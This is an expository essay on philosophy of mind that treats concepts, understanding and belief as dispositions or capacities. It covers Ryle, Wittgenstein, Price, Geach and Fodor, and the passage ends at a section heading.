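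Few philosophers now defend the legend in this form, but many defend a related view. In *Ryle on the Explanatory Role of Knowledge How*, Small (2017) describes the current debate as one between intellectualists, who hold that knowing how to do something consists in knowing truths, and anti-intellectualists, who hold that it consists in being able to do it. Intellectualists can accept Ryle's conclusion, because they deny that using knowledge requires an act of considering it. A person leaving a room turns the doorknob because she knows that this opens the door, without first saying so to herself. Others who believe in inner operations deny the second premise, because they think a complicated act of considering may be made up of operations so simple that nobody could perform them cleverly or stupidly.

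The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* objects that positing mental representations that cause behaviour brings back the difficulties Ryle wanted to solve. The woman at the door knows thousands of truths, and something has to explain why this one guides her hand. An intellectualist can answer that the sight of the door triggers it, with no act of selection. This seems a fair answer to the regress, but the intellectualist then has to accept that at some point people do the right thing without consulting anything. Ryle's argument establishes that point, but not what, if anything, happens inside a person who has this competence.

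Ryle distinguished intelligent from unintelligent performances by what else the person can do. A drunk chess player may make the one move that ruins his opponent's plan. The spectators put it down to luck if most of his other moves break the rules, if he would not repeat the move in the same position and if he can't say what threat it met. They do not need to know what was going through his head. Ryle also thought that regular success is not enough for intelligence, and that people are right not to call a clock intelligent for keeping good time or a circus seal for doing its tricks perfectly. To be intelligent, one has to be ready to notice and correct one's own lapses, and to learn from them. A man walking along a pavement takes each step much like the last, but a mountaineer crossing icy rocks in the dark tests each foothold and changes how he moves when he slips, so he is still learning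 to walk in such conditions.

### What disposition statements are for

Ryle held that true statements have other uses besides reporting facts. This was his reply to a critic who asks, if skill is a disposition, what fact about a person makes it true that they have it. Such a critic holds that the world contains what exists and what happens, and not a further set of things that merely might happen. On Ryle's view, someone who says that John Doe knows French gives the hearer an "inference-ticket". If the hearer learns that Doe has read a telegram in French, they may infer that he understood it. Like a season ticket, the statement can be used repeatedly, for many such inferences. The hearer may also use it to explain things that have happened and to infer what happened earlier.

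On this account, philosophers are wrong to look for a hidden process that must be going on in Doe for the statement to be true. People knew that certain wires conduct electricity before they knew what happens inside a wire. The example is a good reason to deny that the statement about Doe describes a hidden process, but it leaves open whether some inner structure makes the statement true. Ryle went further and denied that having a disposition means being in any particular inner state.

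Some descriptions of people, such as "he is driving carefully", report neither just an event nor just a disposition. Taking care isn't a second activity alongside the driving, because the driver can't stop driving and go on taking care, the way someone who hums while walking can stop walking and go on humming. Care isn't just a disposition either, because people can order a driver to take care now, and it would make no sense to order him to be likely to do things.

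Ryle's solution was that some statements, which he called "mongrel categorical", both report an event and license inferences. To say that a bird is migrating is to report one event, the bird's flight south. But it tells us more about that event than "it is flying south" does, and it can be wrong in more ways. If the bird is only fleeing from a hawk, it is flying south but not migrating. The careful driver is likewise doing one thing. He has not foreseen a runaway donkey, but he is ready for one, and this readiness already affects how he talks to his passenger and handles the controls. Unlike the bird, a soldier who obediently fixes his bayonet has learned what to do, and he would have done something else if the sergeant had given a different order.

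In other cases Ryle relied too heavily on general dispositions. He took "the man boasted from vanity" to mean that the boast fits a general pattern: whenever the man sees a chance to win other people's admiration and envy, he does what he thinks will win them. Alvarez (2015), in *Ryle on Motives and Dispositions*, endorsed an objection from Elizabeth Anscombe, a pupil of Wittgenstein, that a person can boast from vanity once without being vain. According to Alvarez, the explanation requires only that the man wanted admiration on this occasion and believed that boasting might bring it. Ryle allowed that dispositions can be short-lived, so he could say that the man was briefly disposed to seek admiration. But this would describe only what the man wanted then, not his character.

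### Following a game and hearing a tune

Ryle applied this account to understanding what other people say and do. Suppose two people are watching a game of chess, and only one of them knows how to play. Both see the same pieces move, but only the one who knows how to play sees that giving up the bishop was clever. Ryle thought that she was using the same knowledge she would use to play, rather than inferring the hidden thoughts behind the move, as the official doctrine requires. Similarly, someone who knows how to tie a clove-hitch can also picture tying one, spot a pupil's wrong turn and work out from a bad knot where the pupil went wrong. A person who follows an argument is likewise alert to gaps and fallacies, as the speaker should be.

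The two capacities need not be equally good. A poor actor can be an excellent drama critic, and a young sailor who ties complicated knots may be unable to describe them. On this account, understanding comes in degrees because skill does. An ordinary player can follow part of a champion's strategy and see more of it after studying the game. Misunderstanding also requires some competence; only someone who knows some Russian can give a Russian phrase the wrong meaning.

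On Ryle's account, perceiving uses learned expectations in much the same way. His main example is a man who hears "Lillibullero", a tune he knows but may be unable to hum or name. Each note is the one he was listening for, and a wrong note or an early ending would surprise him. He doesn't have to predict the next note to himself or remember earlier performances. A man hearing an unfamiliar waltz knows how other waltzes go, so he is ready for the rhythm but not quite ready for any of the notes, and he has to puzzle out the tune.

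Ryle thought that we can see a thimble in an instant without making a very fast inference. Someone who has learned what thimbles look like is ready for how this one will look from closer up or from the side. Having a visual sensation while ready in this way *is* seeing the thimble. The same account would apply to a person who sees snow on a hillside as cold. They have the sensation of white and are prepared for cold, without having a second item in mind.

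Ryle thought that saying a listener has an abstract idea, or concept, of "Lillibullero" can only mean that he is able to recognise the tune, notice mistakes in it, hum bits of it and so on. A follower of Locke might credit the listener with such an idea because he can recognise the tune on different instruments and at different speeds. But if someone asks him to consider the idea without hearing or imagining any notes, he will find nothing to consider.

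A natural objection is that a familiar tune sounds different from an unfamiliar one as we hear it, so the difference is not just in what the listener would do next. Ryle could accept much of this. He held that the hearing itself goes on in a different way, and he never tried to reduce sensations to dispositions. His account of perceiving therefore combines an event with a readiness. He rejected a third ingredient, such as an act of applying a concept.

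### The pupil who can go on

People often understand things suddenly, which seems to be a problem for dispositional accounts. A skill takes time to acquire and to show, but a person can say at a particular moment, "Now I understand." Ludwig Wittgenstein examined such moments in the *Philosophical Investigations*, published posthumously in 1953.

A teacher writes down the numbers 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 while a pupil looks for the rule. Suddenly the pupil says that he can go on. Wittgenstein described several things that might have happened:

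- The pupil was trying out formulas. When the teacher wrote 19, he tried *n*² + *n* − 1, and the next number, 29, confirmed it, since 25 + 5 − 1 = 29.
- He thought of no formula, but he noticed that the differences between the numbers are 4, 6, 8 and 10.
- He recognised the series as one he already knew.
- He simply wrote down 41, perhaps with a feeling of relief that it was easy.

In each case he may have understood the series, so none of these experiences is necessary for understanding it, and none is sufficient either. The formula could come into the head of someone who had no idea how to use it, like a line of a song in a foreign language. A feeling of relief could come just before the pupil wrote 40, and people would say that he had only thought he understood.

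Wittgenstein found it puzzling to suppose that the real understanding is a further mental process hidden behind these experiences, because the pupil says "Now I understand" without first searching for anything hidden. He also thought that whatever came to the pupil's mind could be applied in more than one way. The word "cube" may bring a picture of a cube to mind, but someone could use that picture to stand for a triangular prism, given a suitable method of projection. Adding lines to show the method would not help, since a person could misread those too. Similarly, a picture of an old man walking uphill with a stick would look the same if he were sliding down backwards.

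Wittgenstein concluded that the circumstances in which the pupil has the experience, not the experience alone, justify him in saying "Now I can go on." When a formula occurs to him, it matters that he has learned algebra and used formulas before. Wittgenstein suggested that the pupil's words may be more like a signal than a description of a mental state, and that others judge by what he does next whether he was right to give it. If he gets stuck, they may say that he was wrong, or that he was able to go on but something put him off. A person who has been trying to remember a tune can also say "Now I know it!" before singing a note, though the whole tune can hardly have passed through their mind at that moment.

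The case makes it hard to identify understanding with any experience, even one shared by all the examples. It is less effective against the view that understanding is a stored item the pupil isn't aware of. Wittgenstein's objection that any item needs interpreting applies to pictures and formulas that a person has to use, but it doesn't obviously apply to something that works in the person without their using it.

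Wittgenstein was also more cautious than Ryle about calling understanding a disposition. He compared "knows" with "can" and "is able to", but he thought that people who call knowledge a disposition tend to have in mind a state of some apparatus, perhaps the brain, which explains what the person does. There should then be two ways to find out whether someone is in that state: examining the apparatus and observing what it does. Teachers use only the second. He also did not think that a pupil must write a definite number of terms correctly to count as having understood.

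The American philosopher Saul Kripke raised a further difficulty in 1982. Someone who understands addition may regularly forget to carry when the numbers are long. They are then disposed to give wrong answers, but what they mean by "plus" still determines which answers they ought to give. Ryle's earlier distinction between competences and liabilities partly answers this. Whoever can calculate can also miscalculate, but he counted the ability to calculate as a competence and the tendency to miscalculate as a liability, like a tendency to trip. Understanding is therefore more than a record of what the person would write. But anyone who wants to explain understanding solely by dispositions still has to say why forgetting to carry is a mistake and not the correct use of a different rule.

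### Was Ryle a behaviourist?

Ryle expected readers to call his book behaviourist, and they did. In philosophy, behaviourism usually means the doctrine that statements about minds can be translated into statements about what people do or would do. Philosophers still disagree about whether Ryle held a version of it. *Ryle and Behaviorism* (2012) contrasts Jason Stanley's reading of him with that of Julia Tanney, who argues that he was not a behaviourist of any sort.

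The standard objection to the doctrine is that its translations are circular. Suppose someone defines the belief that it is raining as a disposition to take an umbrella when going out. A person with this belief may still leave the umbrella at home because they like getting wet or think it has a hole. So the definition must add that the person wants to stay dry and believes that the umbrella will help. Defining the desire raises the same problem, because a person who wants to stay dry will take an umbrella only if they believe that it is raining. Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach raised this difficulty in 1957.

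According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle*, the objection fails because Ryle was describing how people settle disputes about each other's beliefs and abilities, not offering translations. On this reading, he was arguing that any theory that made settling such disputes impossible must be wrong. Ryle's text supports the reading. When he explained how someone who knows that the ice is thin will behave, he added that the person must also care whether it is thin. He also listed feelings and imaginings among the ways a belief shows itself. Anyone trying to define belief in terms of bodily movements would have had to leave out the caring, the feelings and the imaginings. Ryle also accepted that people do sums silently and have tunes running in their heads. He denied only that doing a sum silently is more of a mental achievement than doing it on paper.

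This reading avoids the circularity in Ryle's account, but it leaves the account unable to explain mental facts in non-mental terms. Later philosophers who wanted such an explanation turned to functionalism, which defines beliefs, desires and other mental states together by how they cause one another and behaviour. On this view, the same belief can lead to different behaviour depending on what the person wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies on Ryle's behalf that functionalism brings back hidden causes, though they are now physical.

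The American philosopher Hilary Putnam gave a different argument against behaviourism in the 1960s. He imagined a community of "super-Spartans" who feel pain as other people do and dislike it just as much, but have trained themselves never to wince, cry out or let it affect their voices. In a more extreme version, they do not even admit to being in pain. If this is possible, then being in pain can't consist in behaving in certain ways. A behaviourist may reply that they are still disposed to cry out and that something suppresses the disposition. But that something is their determination to hide the pain, which is another mental state, so the behaviourist's account is again circular.

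The super-Spartan argument is effective against behaviourism about pain, but it does less damage to Ryle's account of understanding. Ryle treated having a sensation as an event in a person's life, whereas he treated understanding as a capacity, and a capacity can exist without ever showing in behaviour. A spy who has vowed never to reveal that she understands Russian still understands it, because she could translate the conversation at the next table if she chose. She also follows the conversation silently, which Ryle would count as an exercise of the capacity. Belief is a harder case, since he took it to be a tendency, and a tendency that never has any effect is hard to distinguish from no tendency at all. But a super-Spartan believer would presumably still draw conclusions and feel surprise in private.

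### Judgements and acts of knowing

Geach accepted that beliefs are dispositions of a kind, but he argued that there are also acts of judgement, which occur at particular times. He thought Ryle was wrong to treat reports of these acts as partly hypothetical statements about behaviour. For example, a woman in a meeting may realise at ten past three that she has left the oven on. She may not move or speak, and she may not have believed it a minute earlier. Geach did not think such acts are processes with a measurable length. It makes sense to ask when she realised it, but not how long the judgement went on.

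Ryle could accept that realising something happens at a particular moment without accepting a special inner act. Verbs like "win" and "solve" also apply at a particular moment, but winning a race is just running it and coming first, with no further act by the runner. Perhaps realising is like winning. But we can say what the runner did that amounted to winning, and it is harder to say what the woman in the meeting did that amounted to realising. She may have had an image of the kitchen, or the word "oven" may have come to her, but she could have had either without judging anything. Ryle would add that she was now ready to get up, phone a neighbour or worry. This makes her judgement something like the bird's migration, except that it is much less clear which event corresponds to the flight south.

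Geach's argument therefore gives good reason to think that some judgements are datable occurrences. It doesn't follow that having a concept or understanding a word is also an occurrence. Geach held that concepts are abilities, which people exercise in judging.

John Cook Wilson, who taught at Oxford a generation before Ryle, thought that someone who knows a fact while asleep has a capacity, and that exercising it means being consciously aware of the fact. Longworth (2025) showed in *Gilbert Ryle as a Fidgetty Cook Wilsonian* that Ryle had once held a similar view, and as late as 1945 still wrote of people "knowing" a rule while they reasoned. By 1949 Ryle had rejected the idea of conscious acts of knowing because he thought knowledge shows itself in many different ways.

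Longworth argued that this ground is too weak, because knowledge could be fundamentally a capacity for conscious awareness of facts even though people use it in many different ways. A disposition can have one basic manifestation and many others that depend on it. A hard object resists being dented, makes a sharp sound when something strikes it and hurts people who bump into it, but it makes the sharp sound because it resists denting. The basic manifestation also doesn't have to occur every time the disposition is exercised. For example, a man's capacity to lift 50 kilograms explains how he lifts 25.

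Longworth (2025), in *Knowledge as a Capacity*, took up the suggestion that Ryle's capacity is instead a capacity to act, think and feel in the light of facts. In an example he took from the philosopher Jennifer Hornsby, Edmund keeps to the edge of a frozen pond because a friend has told him that the ice in the middle is thin. The friend had no idea whether it was thin and only wanted to keep Edmund away from the middle, but the ice is in fact thin. Edmund keeps to the edge because he believes that the ice is thin, but not because it is thin, since he doesn't know this. If he had tested the ice himself, the fact could have been his reason.

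Cook Wilson could agree that people who know things have this further capacity, but he would say they have it because they can bring the facts to mind. Sight similarly enables people to avoid obstacles without being a capacity to avoid them. Longworth found no argument in Ryle that settles which capacity is the knowledge itself. He also thought that conscious awareness plays some part in acting for reasons, because a person who can't recall a fact when they need it can't act on it. But this shows only that the fact must be available, since a skater who knows the pond well can steer around the thin ice while thinking about something else.

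## Concepts as capacities to recognise: Price

Price credited Ryle with making clear that people can act intelligently without thinking beforehand. But he looked for the roots of thinking in recognition, which he called the "fundamental intellectual process" in *Thinking and Experience*, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Ryle's examples were mostly skills that people learn, such as chess and tying knots, whereas Price started from the ability to find a thing familiar when coming across it, which cats have too.

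Price thought that recognition is possible only because the world repeats itself. There are many red things and many worms, and a creature that never met the same kind of thing twice would never form a concept. Some philosophers explain this repetition by saying that all red things share a universal, redness. Others say that red things only resemble each other, and that something counts as red if it resembles a few standard examples, such as a tomato, a brick and a pillar-box, as closely as those examples resemble one another. Price found both descriptions acceptable and designed his account of concepts to fit either. On both, the concept of red is a person's capacity to recognise red things, not the universal or the set of examples.

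### Red and a lump of lead

Price distinguished two kinds of recognition. In primary recognition, someone recognises a feature present in experience, as when they look at a tomato and recognise it as red. Secondary recognition goes beyond what is present. A person who recognises a grey lump as lead sees its colour and dull shine, and takes these as signs that it is lead.

Neither kind of recognition requires people to compare the thing with samples they remember. Someone who calls a man tall relies in some way on having met people of various heights, but doesn't usually recall any of them. On Price's account, past experience leaves a trace that a new instance activates. The person then finds the instance familiar and reacts suitably. They may be unable to name or picture what they have recognised, such as the look by which they know a friend. To recognise the friend as a particular individual,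 they must also assume that a continuous history connects the person in front of them with the one who had that look before.

People can mistake other metals for lead, but Price argued that primary recognition cannot go wrong in this way. He divided it into noticing a feature and having an apparent memory of it. He held that noticing can be incomplete but not incorrect. For example, someone may notice that a thing is red without noticing which shade of red it is. The memory does not have to be genuine either. Price imagined a creature that came into existence one second ago with all the apparent memories of a normal adult. If it were a cat, it would recognise the look of a mouse the first time it saw one. He concluded that primary recognition is "non-fallible", meaning that truth and falsity do not yet apply to it.

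Broad suspected "very thin ice" in what Price said about noticing. Price had also insisted that memory is essential to all intelligent behaviour and that philosophers had neglected this. Broad thought the example of the new cat made the claim about memory almost empty, because if a groundless feeling of familiarity counts as memory, the claim means little more than that people recognise only what feels familiar to them.

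The feeling of familiarity also seems insufficient for recognition. A drug that made every smell seem familiar would not make anyone better at recognising smells. We would say that the new cat recognises mice because it would find mice familiar and shoes unfamiliar. This suggests that recognition depends on a disposition to sort things, and that the feeling matters only as one effect of that disposition.

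Broad had another objection to the example of lead. Price held that people can recognise something by a sign only if they can also recognise it directly, and have done so in the past when the sign and the thing occurred together. The coldness of snow meets this condition, because people have touched snow while looking at it. But being lead partly means behaving in certain ways, such as melting at a fairly low temperature, and nobody can recognise this directly by looking or touching. If Broad was right, even an ordinary concept like lead doesn't fit Price's scheme.

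### The cat that waits for a mouse

Price used the term "sign-cognition" for any case in which a sign brings something absent to mind, as a knock at the door brings to mind a visitor. He thought it was the typical achievement of animal minds and argued that it already resembles thinking. It can be mistaken, and it concerns something that isn't present to the senses. It is also abstract, since a cat reacts in much the same way to anything that looks enough like a mouse of one size or colour or another.

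Suppose a cat hears scratching behind a skirting board and settles down to wait. The scratching stops, but the cat stays. Price wanted to explain how the cat can still have a mouse in mind when it has no words and perhaps no image of a mouse. He answered that the cat has a lasting disposition to recognise mice, which the scratching has partly activated. The disposition remains in this state, which he called sub-activation, until a mouse appears or the cat gives up. Meanwhile the cat is prepared for a mouse. It crouches, becomes more sensitive to other signs of a mouse, and notices a rustle it would normally ignore. A person in the same state might also say something or have a mental image. This preparedness is most likely to outlast the sign if what it signifies is still some way off and matters to the animal.

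Price even found counterparts of logical words in such behaviour. While the cat waits, it has an experience that people would express as "not yet", and if no mouse comes, one they would express as "no mouse after all". It is also ready to do one thing if the mouse does this and another if the mouse does that.

His account of "if" was more elaborate. Suppose that scratching and a mousy smell are each a weak sign of a mouse, but a strong sign together. The cat hears scratching and smells nothing. The scratching partly arouses the strong expectation that both signs together would produce, but the absence of the smell holds it back. Price thought that the cat's state corresponds to the thought that if there is also a smell, there will be a mouse. A sceptic could say that the cat just weakly expects a mouse. The difference would have to show in the cat's behaviour, such as whether it goes to the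 hole and sniffs.

Price rejected the view that words are simply another kind of sign. Someone who hears "There is a mouse in the kitchen" may understand it but not expect a mouse, because they don't believe it. If they do expect one, it is because they understood the sentence. Treating words as signs also leaves out the speaker, who can use the word "mouse" to think about mice when nothing nearby suggests them. Price held that people learn their basic words from examples, gradually and by trial and error. After that, they can think about crocodiles in words alone, because their use of the word is linked to their memory of what crocodiles are like.

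### Groping for the right word

Price rejected the inspection view, but he made a good case for it. His main argument was that people always think more than they put into words or images. Someone writing a letter of condolence may reject "sad" and then "tragic" at once, before finding a better word, so they must be judging both words by something other than a word. Likewise, speakers can keep only a few words in mind at a time, far too few to express a coherent thought, yet near the end of a long sentence they still choose words that suit its beginning.

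Habit only partly explains why the words and images in people's thinking are fragmentary. People do need fewer of them for a familiar thought, as they need fewer notes for a lecture they have given many times. But their words and images are also fragmentary when they are working out a problem for the first time. The inspection view explains these facts by supposing that the thinker has a pattern of universals or abstract ideas before the mind and chooses words to fit it.

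Price first replied that when he thought of dogs or triangles in their absence, he could find no universal or abstract idea by introspection. He found it very odd to suggest that someone could inspect being-a-dog apart from any dogs. He also pointed out that if abstract ideas exist only in people's minds, there must be a separate abstract idea of a dog each time someone thinks of dogs. Price did not regard this as decisive. Broad took it more seriously because it would mean that a geometer who returned to a proof the next day was studying a different triangle, which makes Locke's account of mathematics hard to understand.

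Price's failure to find an inner object by introspection is only limited evidence that there isn't one. Other philosophers have reported finding one, and such an object might guide a thinker even if introspection can't detect it. Price therefore needed to explain the same facts without an inner object.

Price used the idea he had applied to the cat to explain how a writer chooses words. When someone starts to write about a friend's death, many related dispositions become partly active, and the writer feels ready to use some words and images and to suppress others. "Sad" is wrong because it isn't what the writer was ready to say, much as a wrong note surprises Ryle's listener. The writer doesn't need to compare the word with an inner pattern. The readiness also lasts throughout the sentence, which is how its end can suit its beginning. Price thought that philosophers had posited inner objects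 because they found it suspicious that anyone could think of an absent thing, and wanted something present to take its place.

This answer gives up the inner object but still involves an occurrent state, since a felt readiness occurs at a particular time and introspection can reveal it. In the Gifford Lectures, Price gave a similar account of considering a proposition without accepting or rejecting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this state as an experienced readiness to work out what the truth of the proposition would involve.

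It is less clear that the feeling does the guiding. One person may feel ready to talk about wolves and another about dogs. If the two feelings differ, and every other thought also has its own feeling, then feelings carry as much information as abstract ideas were supposed to, and Price would have to explain how people tell them apart. If the feelings are alike, one thought is about wolves and the other about dogs because different dispositions are partly active. The second option fits the rest of Price's account better. It also explains how someone can start to make a point and find that they have none. The feeling would then be an unreliable sign of readiness, like the relief Wittgenstein's pupil feels just before he writes down the wrong number.

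Price did not explain what physically happens when a disposition becomes partly active, but psychologists later found an effect that fits the idea. In 1971 David Meyer and Roger Schvaneveldt reported that people are quicker to recognise "butter" as a word if they see it with "bread" than with an unrelated word. This is good evidence that thinking of one thing can make people readier to recognise another, but it doesn't show whether a disposition or a stored item has become active.

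### From recognising to rephrasing

At the end of *Thinking and Experience*, Price described the ways in which someone can show that they have a concept. The concept of an omelette illustrates the range:

- recognising an omelette on a plate, which Price considered the minimal manifestation;
- smelling eggs and butter from the next room and laying the table;
- picturing an omelette;
- drawing one, or making a model of one;
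- cooking one;
- talking sensibly about omelettes and understanding what other people say about them;
- being ready to put what one has said, or what someone else has said, in different words.

Price thought that understanding is fullest when someone can say the same thing in different words. A parrot can repeat a definition, as can a student who has memorised it, but both may be unable to rephrase it.

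On this account a concept is a multi-track disposition, but Price gave one track, recognition, a special place. He held that nobody fully has a concept unless they can recognise its instances. He called concepts that meet this requirement "cashable". The concept of a unicorn meets it, since people who know what a unicorn is would recognise one if it appeared. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the requirement very implausible by present standards. Physicists, for example, have the concept of an electron, though nobody can recognise an electron by sight.

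Price might say that a physicist recognises electrons by signs, such as a track in a cloud chamber. But by his own rule, the physicist must once have recognised an electron directly, along with its track, and nobody has ever done this. He could instead say that physicists define "electron" by means of other concepts, such as mass and electric charge. Charge is no easier to see, so it too must be defined by other concepts, and the chain of definitions is long before it reaches anything that people can recognise. By then, most of the physicist's understanding consists in being able to calculate, explain and infer. Ordinary concepts such as Tuesday and debt raise the same difficulty, because people know what Tuesdays and debts are but can't identify either just by looking.

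Recognition may not be sufficient either. A child can learn to pick out barometers without knowing that they measure air pressure. Price could say that the child has the concept of a thing with that appearance, but not the concept of a barometer. This seems right, but then the difference between the two concepts lies in what the child can do besides recognise barometers.

### Geach on judging

Geach regarded concepts as abilities that people exercise in judging. In *Mental Acts* (1957), he attacked a rival theory, which he called abstractionism, that people get concepts by picking out a feature in experience and ignoring everything else. Locke's story of the child who forms the idea of a man is a clear example.

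Geach argued that logical concepts cannot come from experience in this way, because nothing we see or hear has a feature called "not" or "or". Price's disappointed cat does have a suitable experience, but people can judge that there is no elephant in the fridge without ever having expected one. Number concepts are also a problem, because the same shoes on a rack can be counted as twelve shoes or six pairs. They look the same either way, so their number isn't a feature that someone could pick out before deciding what to count.

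Geach thought the theory failed even for colours. People have the concepts of both red and coloured, but a tomato does not have one visible feature that makes it red and another that makes it coloured, so nobody could attend to its being coloured while ignoring its being red.

Price has a fairly good reply about colours. According to Broad, Price assumed only an innate tendency to be struck by likenesses that stand out against a background of differences, not that people deliberately compare things and abstract from them. Someone who sees red, blue and green things among grey ones might acquire one disposition, and someone who sees red things among blue and green ones might acquire another. The two dispositions would respond to different ranges of things, even though a tomato has only one colour. This reply seems harder to extend to "not" or to numbers.

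The two philosophers also disagreed about where concepts begin. Judgements are true or false, but Price held that primary recognition is neither. So if concepts are abilities to judge, a cat that merely finds a mouse familiar has not yet exercised one. Price could reply that the cat does more than this once it waits for a mouse, because its expectation can be mistaken. He would still have to show that a disappointed expectation is enough like a false judgement.

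### Acting as if

Price treated belief similarly in his Gifford Lectures. He compared a belief to a taste for oysters, which is not an event, although acquiring or losing it is.

The simplest dispositional theory is that to believe something is to be disposed to act as if it were true. Price found a version of it in an article that R. B. Braithwaite, a Cambridge philosopher, published in the early 1930s. A defender of this theory has to add that the believer has at some time thought of the proposition, because people acted as if vitamins were good for them long before anyone had heard of vitamins. Price then tried to say what "as if it were true" means:

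1. It might mean acting as a person would who believed the proposition. But this explains belief in terms of belief.
2. It might mean acting in the way that would suit the facts if the proposition were true. But most people who believe that Vladivostok is a large town are doing exactly what they would do if it were a village.
3. It might mean acting in this way when the proposition matters to what one is doing. But a man who believes that toadstools are poisonous may eat one for breakfast because he takes it for a mushroom. He would have to believe that the proposition was relevant, so the account is circular again.

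To avoid the circle, Price borrowed an idea from Ramsey. When people come to believe something, they add it to a stock of premises that they are disposed to use in deciding what to do. If you believe this afternoon's bus will be crowded, you may combine this with other premises and decide to arrive early or go by bicycle.

Price thought that this version of the theory was not circular, but the theory still depends on what it means for a premise to be in stock when nobody is using it. If it means only that the person is ready to use the premise, the stock adds nothing to the disposition. If it means that something stored in the person explains this readiness, the theory becomes a version of the representational view.

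Even with this repair, Price thought the theory too narrow. King Canute's courtiers flattered him in ways that implied he could turn back the tide, and he ordered it back because he disbelieved them and wanted to prove them wrong. One of Price's teachers bet on a horse because its name was Aristotle, without believing that it would win. Price himself believed that a land bridge had once joined Britain to the Continent, but he had never had occasion to act on this. The theory allows for this belief, since he would have acted on it in suitable circumstances. But if only actions are good evidence of belief, neither he nor anyone else could find out that he held it, yet he was quite sure that he did.

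### Surprise, inference and assent

Price therefore added feelings to the list of manifestations. He argued in the Gifford Lectures that a person's surprise when something turns out to be false is about the best evidence that they believed it, and that the degree of surprise shows how firmly. The first European to see a platypus had probably never asked himself whether furry animals lay eggs, but he was surprised because he had taken it for granted that they do not. A two-year-old would not have made that assumption, and so would have found a platypus no odder than anything else.

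Beliefs also limit which emotions people can have. Nobody can hope for something they consider certain or impossible. A schoolboy may spend twelve hours fearing that the headmaster will send for him. When the summons comes, he can no longer fear that it will come, and he fears the interview instead.

People also draw conclusions from what they believe, often with less confidence than they had in the premise. In Price's example from the Gifford Lectures, someone in the Lake District is sure that it will rain all day and knows that heavy rain usually makes the brook impassable. They will think it likely, but not certain, that nobody will be able to cross by evening.

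Price saw that defining belief by inference would be circular, because inferring something is a way of coming to believe it. He suggested instead that the whole disposition tends to spread from one proposition to others that follow from it. This avoids the word "infer", but his account still explains one belief partly by its effect on others. It also refers to hope, which depends on further beliefs, since people hope only for what they think would be good. So Price was describing how beliefs, feelings and actions fit together, and like Ryle, he could not explain belief in other terms.

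Inner assent is on the list too. Price thought that people notice themselves assenting when they weigh evidence, draw a conclusion deliberately or ask themselves whether they believe something. Assent to a new conclusion also starts a belief. But people can believe something without assenting to it. A man may behave in every way as if his college could not manage without him and feel hurt when it does, yet sincerely answer "Of course not" when someone asks whether he thinks he is indispensable. Price was willing to say that this man has an unconscious belief.

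In *Half-Belief*, another of the Gifford Lectures, Price described people who have only part of the usual disposition. One man prays with reverence in church on Sundays and inwardly assents to what he hears, but on other days he seldom prays or forgives anyone. He isn't a hypocrite, and his belief isn't simply weak, since on Sundays it may be strong. Another man steps into a busy street to avoid walking under a ladder, but walks under it without a qualm when he is late for a train. A playgoer weeps for the heroine but does not telephone the police. In each case the person's attitude changes with the situation, although the evidence stays the same.

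A defender of the Occurrence Analysis could say that the churchgoer is disposed to assent only on Sundays. This reply is less plausible for the man who avoids ladders, since he may never assent to the idea that they are unlucky, even while he is stepping off the pavement to avoid one. Price's account covers both cases, but it may leave no correct answer to whether the churchgoer believes in God, except a description of what he does, thinks and feels on different days.

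### How people know what they believe

On Price's account, people learn what they believe from how they have felt and behaved on many occasions, not by observing their beliefs directly. They learn that they are timid in roughly the same way.

The longer list of manifestations makes this less alarming than it would be on the acting-as-if theory. Other people can see what a man does, but only he experiences his slight surprise when the rain holds off or his assent when he considers the forecast. So he usually has more evidence about what he believes than they do, and Price thought it sensible to ask him. But he can still be wrong. Price imagined feeling quite sure that a friend would return a valuable book, yet writing his own name and address in it before handing it over, which suggests that he had some doubt.

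This does not fully explain Price's certainty about the land bridge. He could point out that he assented whenever he considered it, but assent is only one of many manifestations, and he had argued that it can mislead.

The Oxford philosopher Gareth Evans suggested a better explanation in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). A person who wants to know whether she believes that there will be another world war thinks about world affairs, not about herself. Price's account of assent helps explain why this works. When she considers the evidence and assents, she acquires the belief or confirms one she already had, so she is usually right when she says that she believes it, even if she hasn't observed any of her dispositions.

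A person can find out what she believes by thinking about the question only as far as her conduct and feelings follow her assent. Price described a man who says that nobody can do a good day's work without a good night's sleep, but who repeatedly plays bridge until half past one in the morning before a heavy day. He will agree with the claim every time he thinks about it, so he would do better to ask the people he plays bridge with whether he really believes it, since they see how late he stays up.

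## Concepts as stored representations: Fodor and his critics

Price's theory of belief left it unclear what it means for a premise to be in a person's stock while they are not using it. On the representational view, the person literally stores an inner item that represents the premise and helps to cause what they later think and do. Concepts are the smaller items that make up such premises. Like Locke's ideas, they are particular things inside the thinker, but the thinker doesn't have to inspect them. Psychologists can learn about them as geneticists first learned about genes, by working out what would explain their observations. Price's failure to find an abstract idea of a dog when he introspected is therefore no objection to this view.

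Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, defended a recent version of this view. On their account, the thoughts that tigers have stripes and that tigers are orange are about the same animals because both contain the same representation of tigers. The theory also has testable consequences. Other things being equal, inferring something takes longer than retrieving it, so someone who has stored the belief that there are eight planets, but has to infer that there are fewer than 127, should agree to the first claim more quickly than to the second. A defender of dispositions could reply that some dispositions take longer to manifest, but would then have to explain why the disposition to agree to the second claim is one of them.

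The view also has to explain what makes an inner item represent dogs, since the item need not look like a dog. Fodor's answer in the 1980s was, roughly, that dogs activate it. A fox at dusk may activate it too, but only because dogs do. Foxes wouldn't activate it if dogs didn't, but dogs could activate it even if foxes didn't. This dependence is why taking the fox for a dog is a mistake. Stainton and Viger (2000), reviewing Fodor's book *Concepts*, described his theory as atomistic, meaning that a person can have one concept without having any others. The theory still relies on dispositions, since it concerns what would activate the item, but they need not include an ability to tell dogs from foxes.

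### Thinking about dogs as such

In *Having Concepts* (2004), Fodor used the name "concept pragmatism" for the view that having a concept consists in knowing certain facts or knowing how to do certain things, above all how to sort things and draw inferences. He attributed this view to Ryle, Wittgenstein and almost every other important twentieth-century philosopher of mind. He argued instead that having the concept of a dog is being able to think about dogs as such. He needed "as such" because, if dogs are Granny's favourite animals, a person who thinks about Granny's favourite animals is thinking about dogs, but may not have the concept of a dog.

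Fodor explained mental dispositions in terms of mental events, whereas Ryle gave priority to dispositions, so Fodor's view differs from accounts of concepts as abilities even though it sounds like one. Fodor took thinking about a dog to be an event with causes and effects. Swann's obsession with Odette, in Proust's novel, is largely a disposition to have thoughts about her that he can't stop, much as fragility is a disposition to break.

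### The circularity argument

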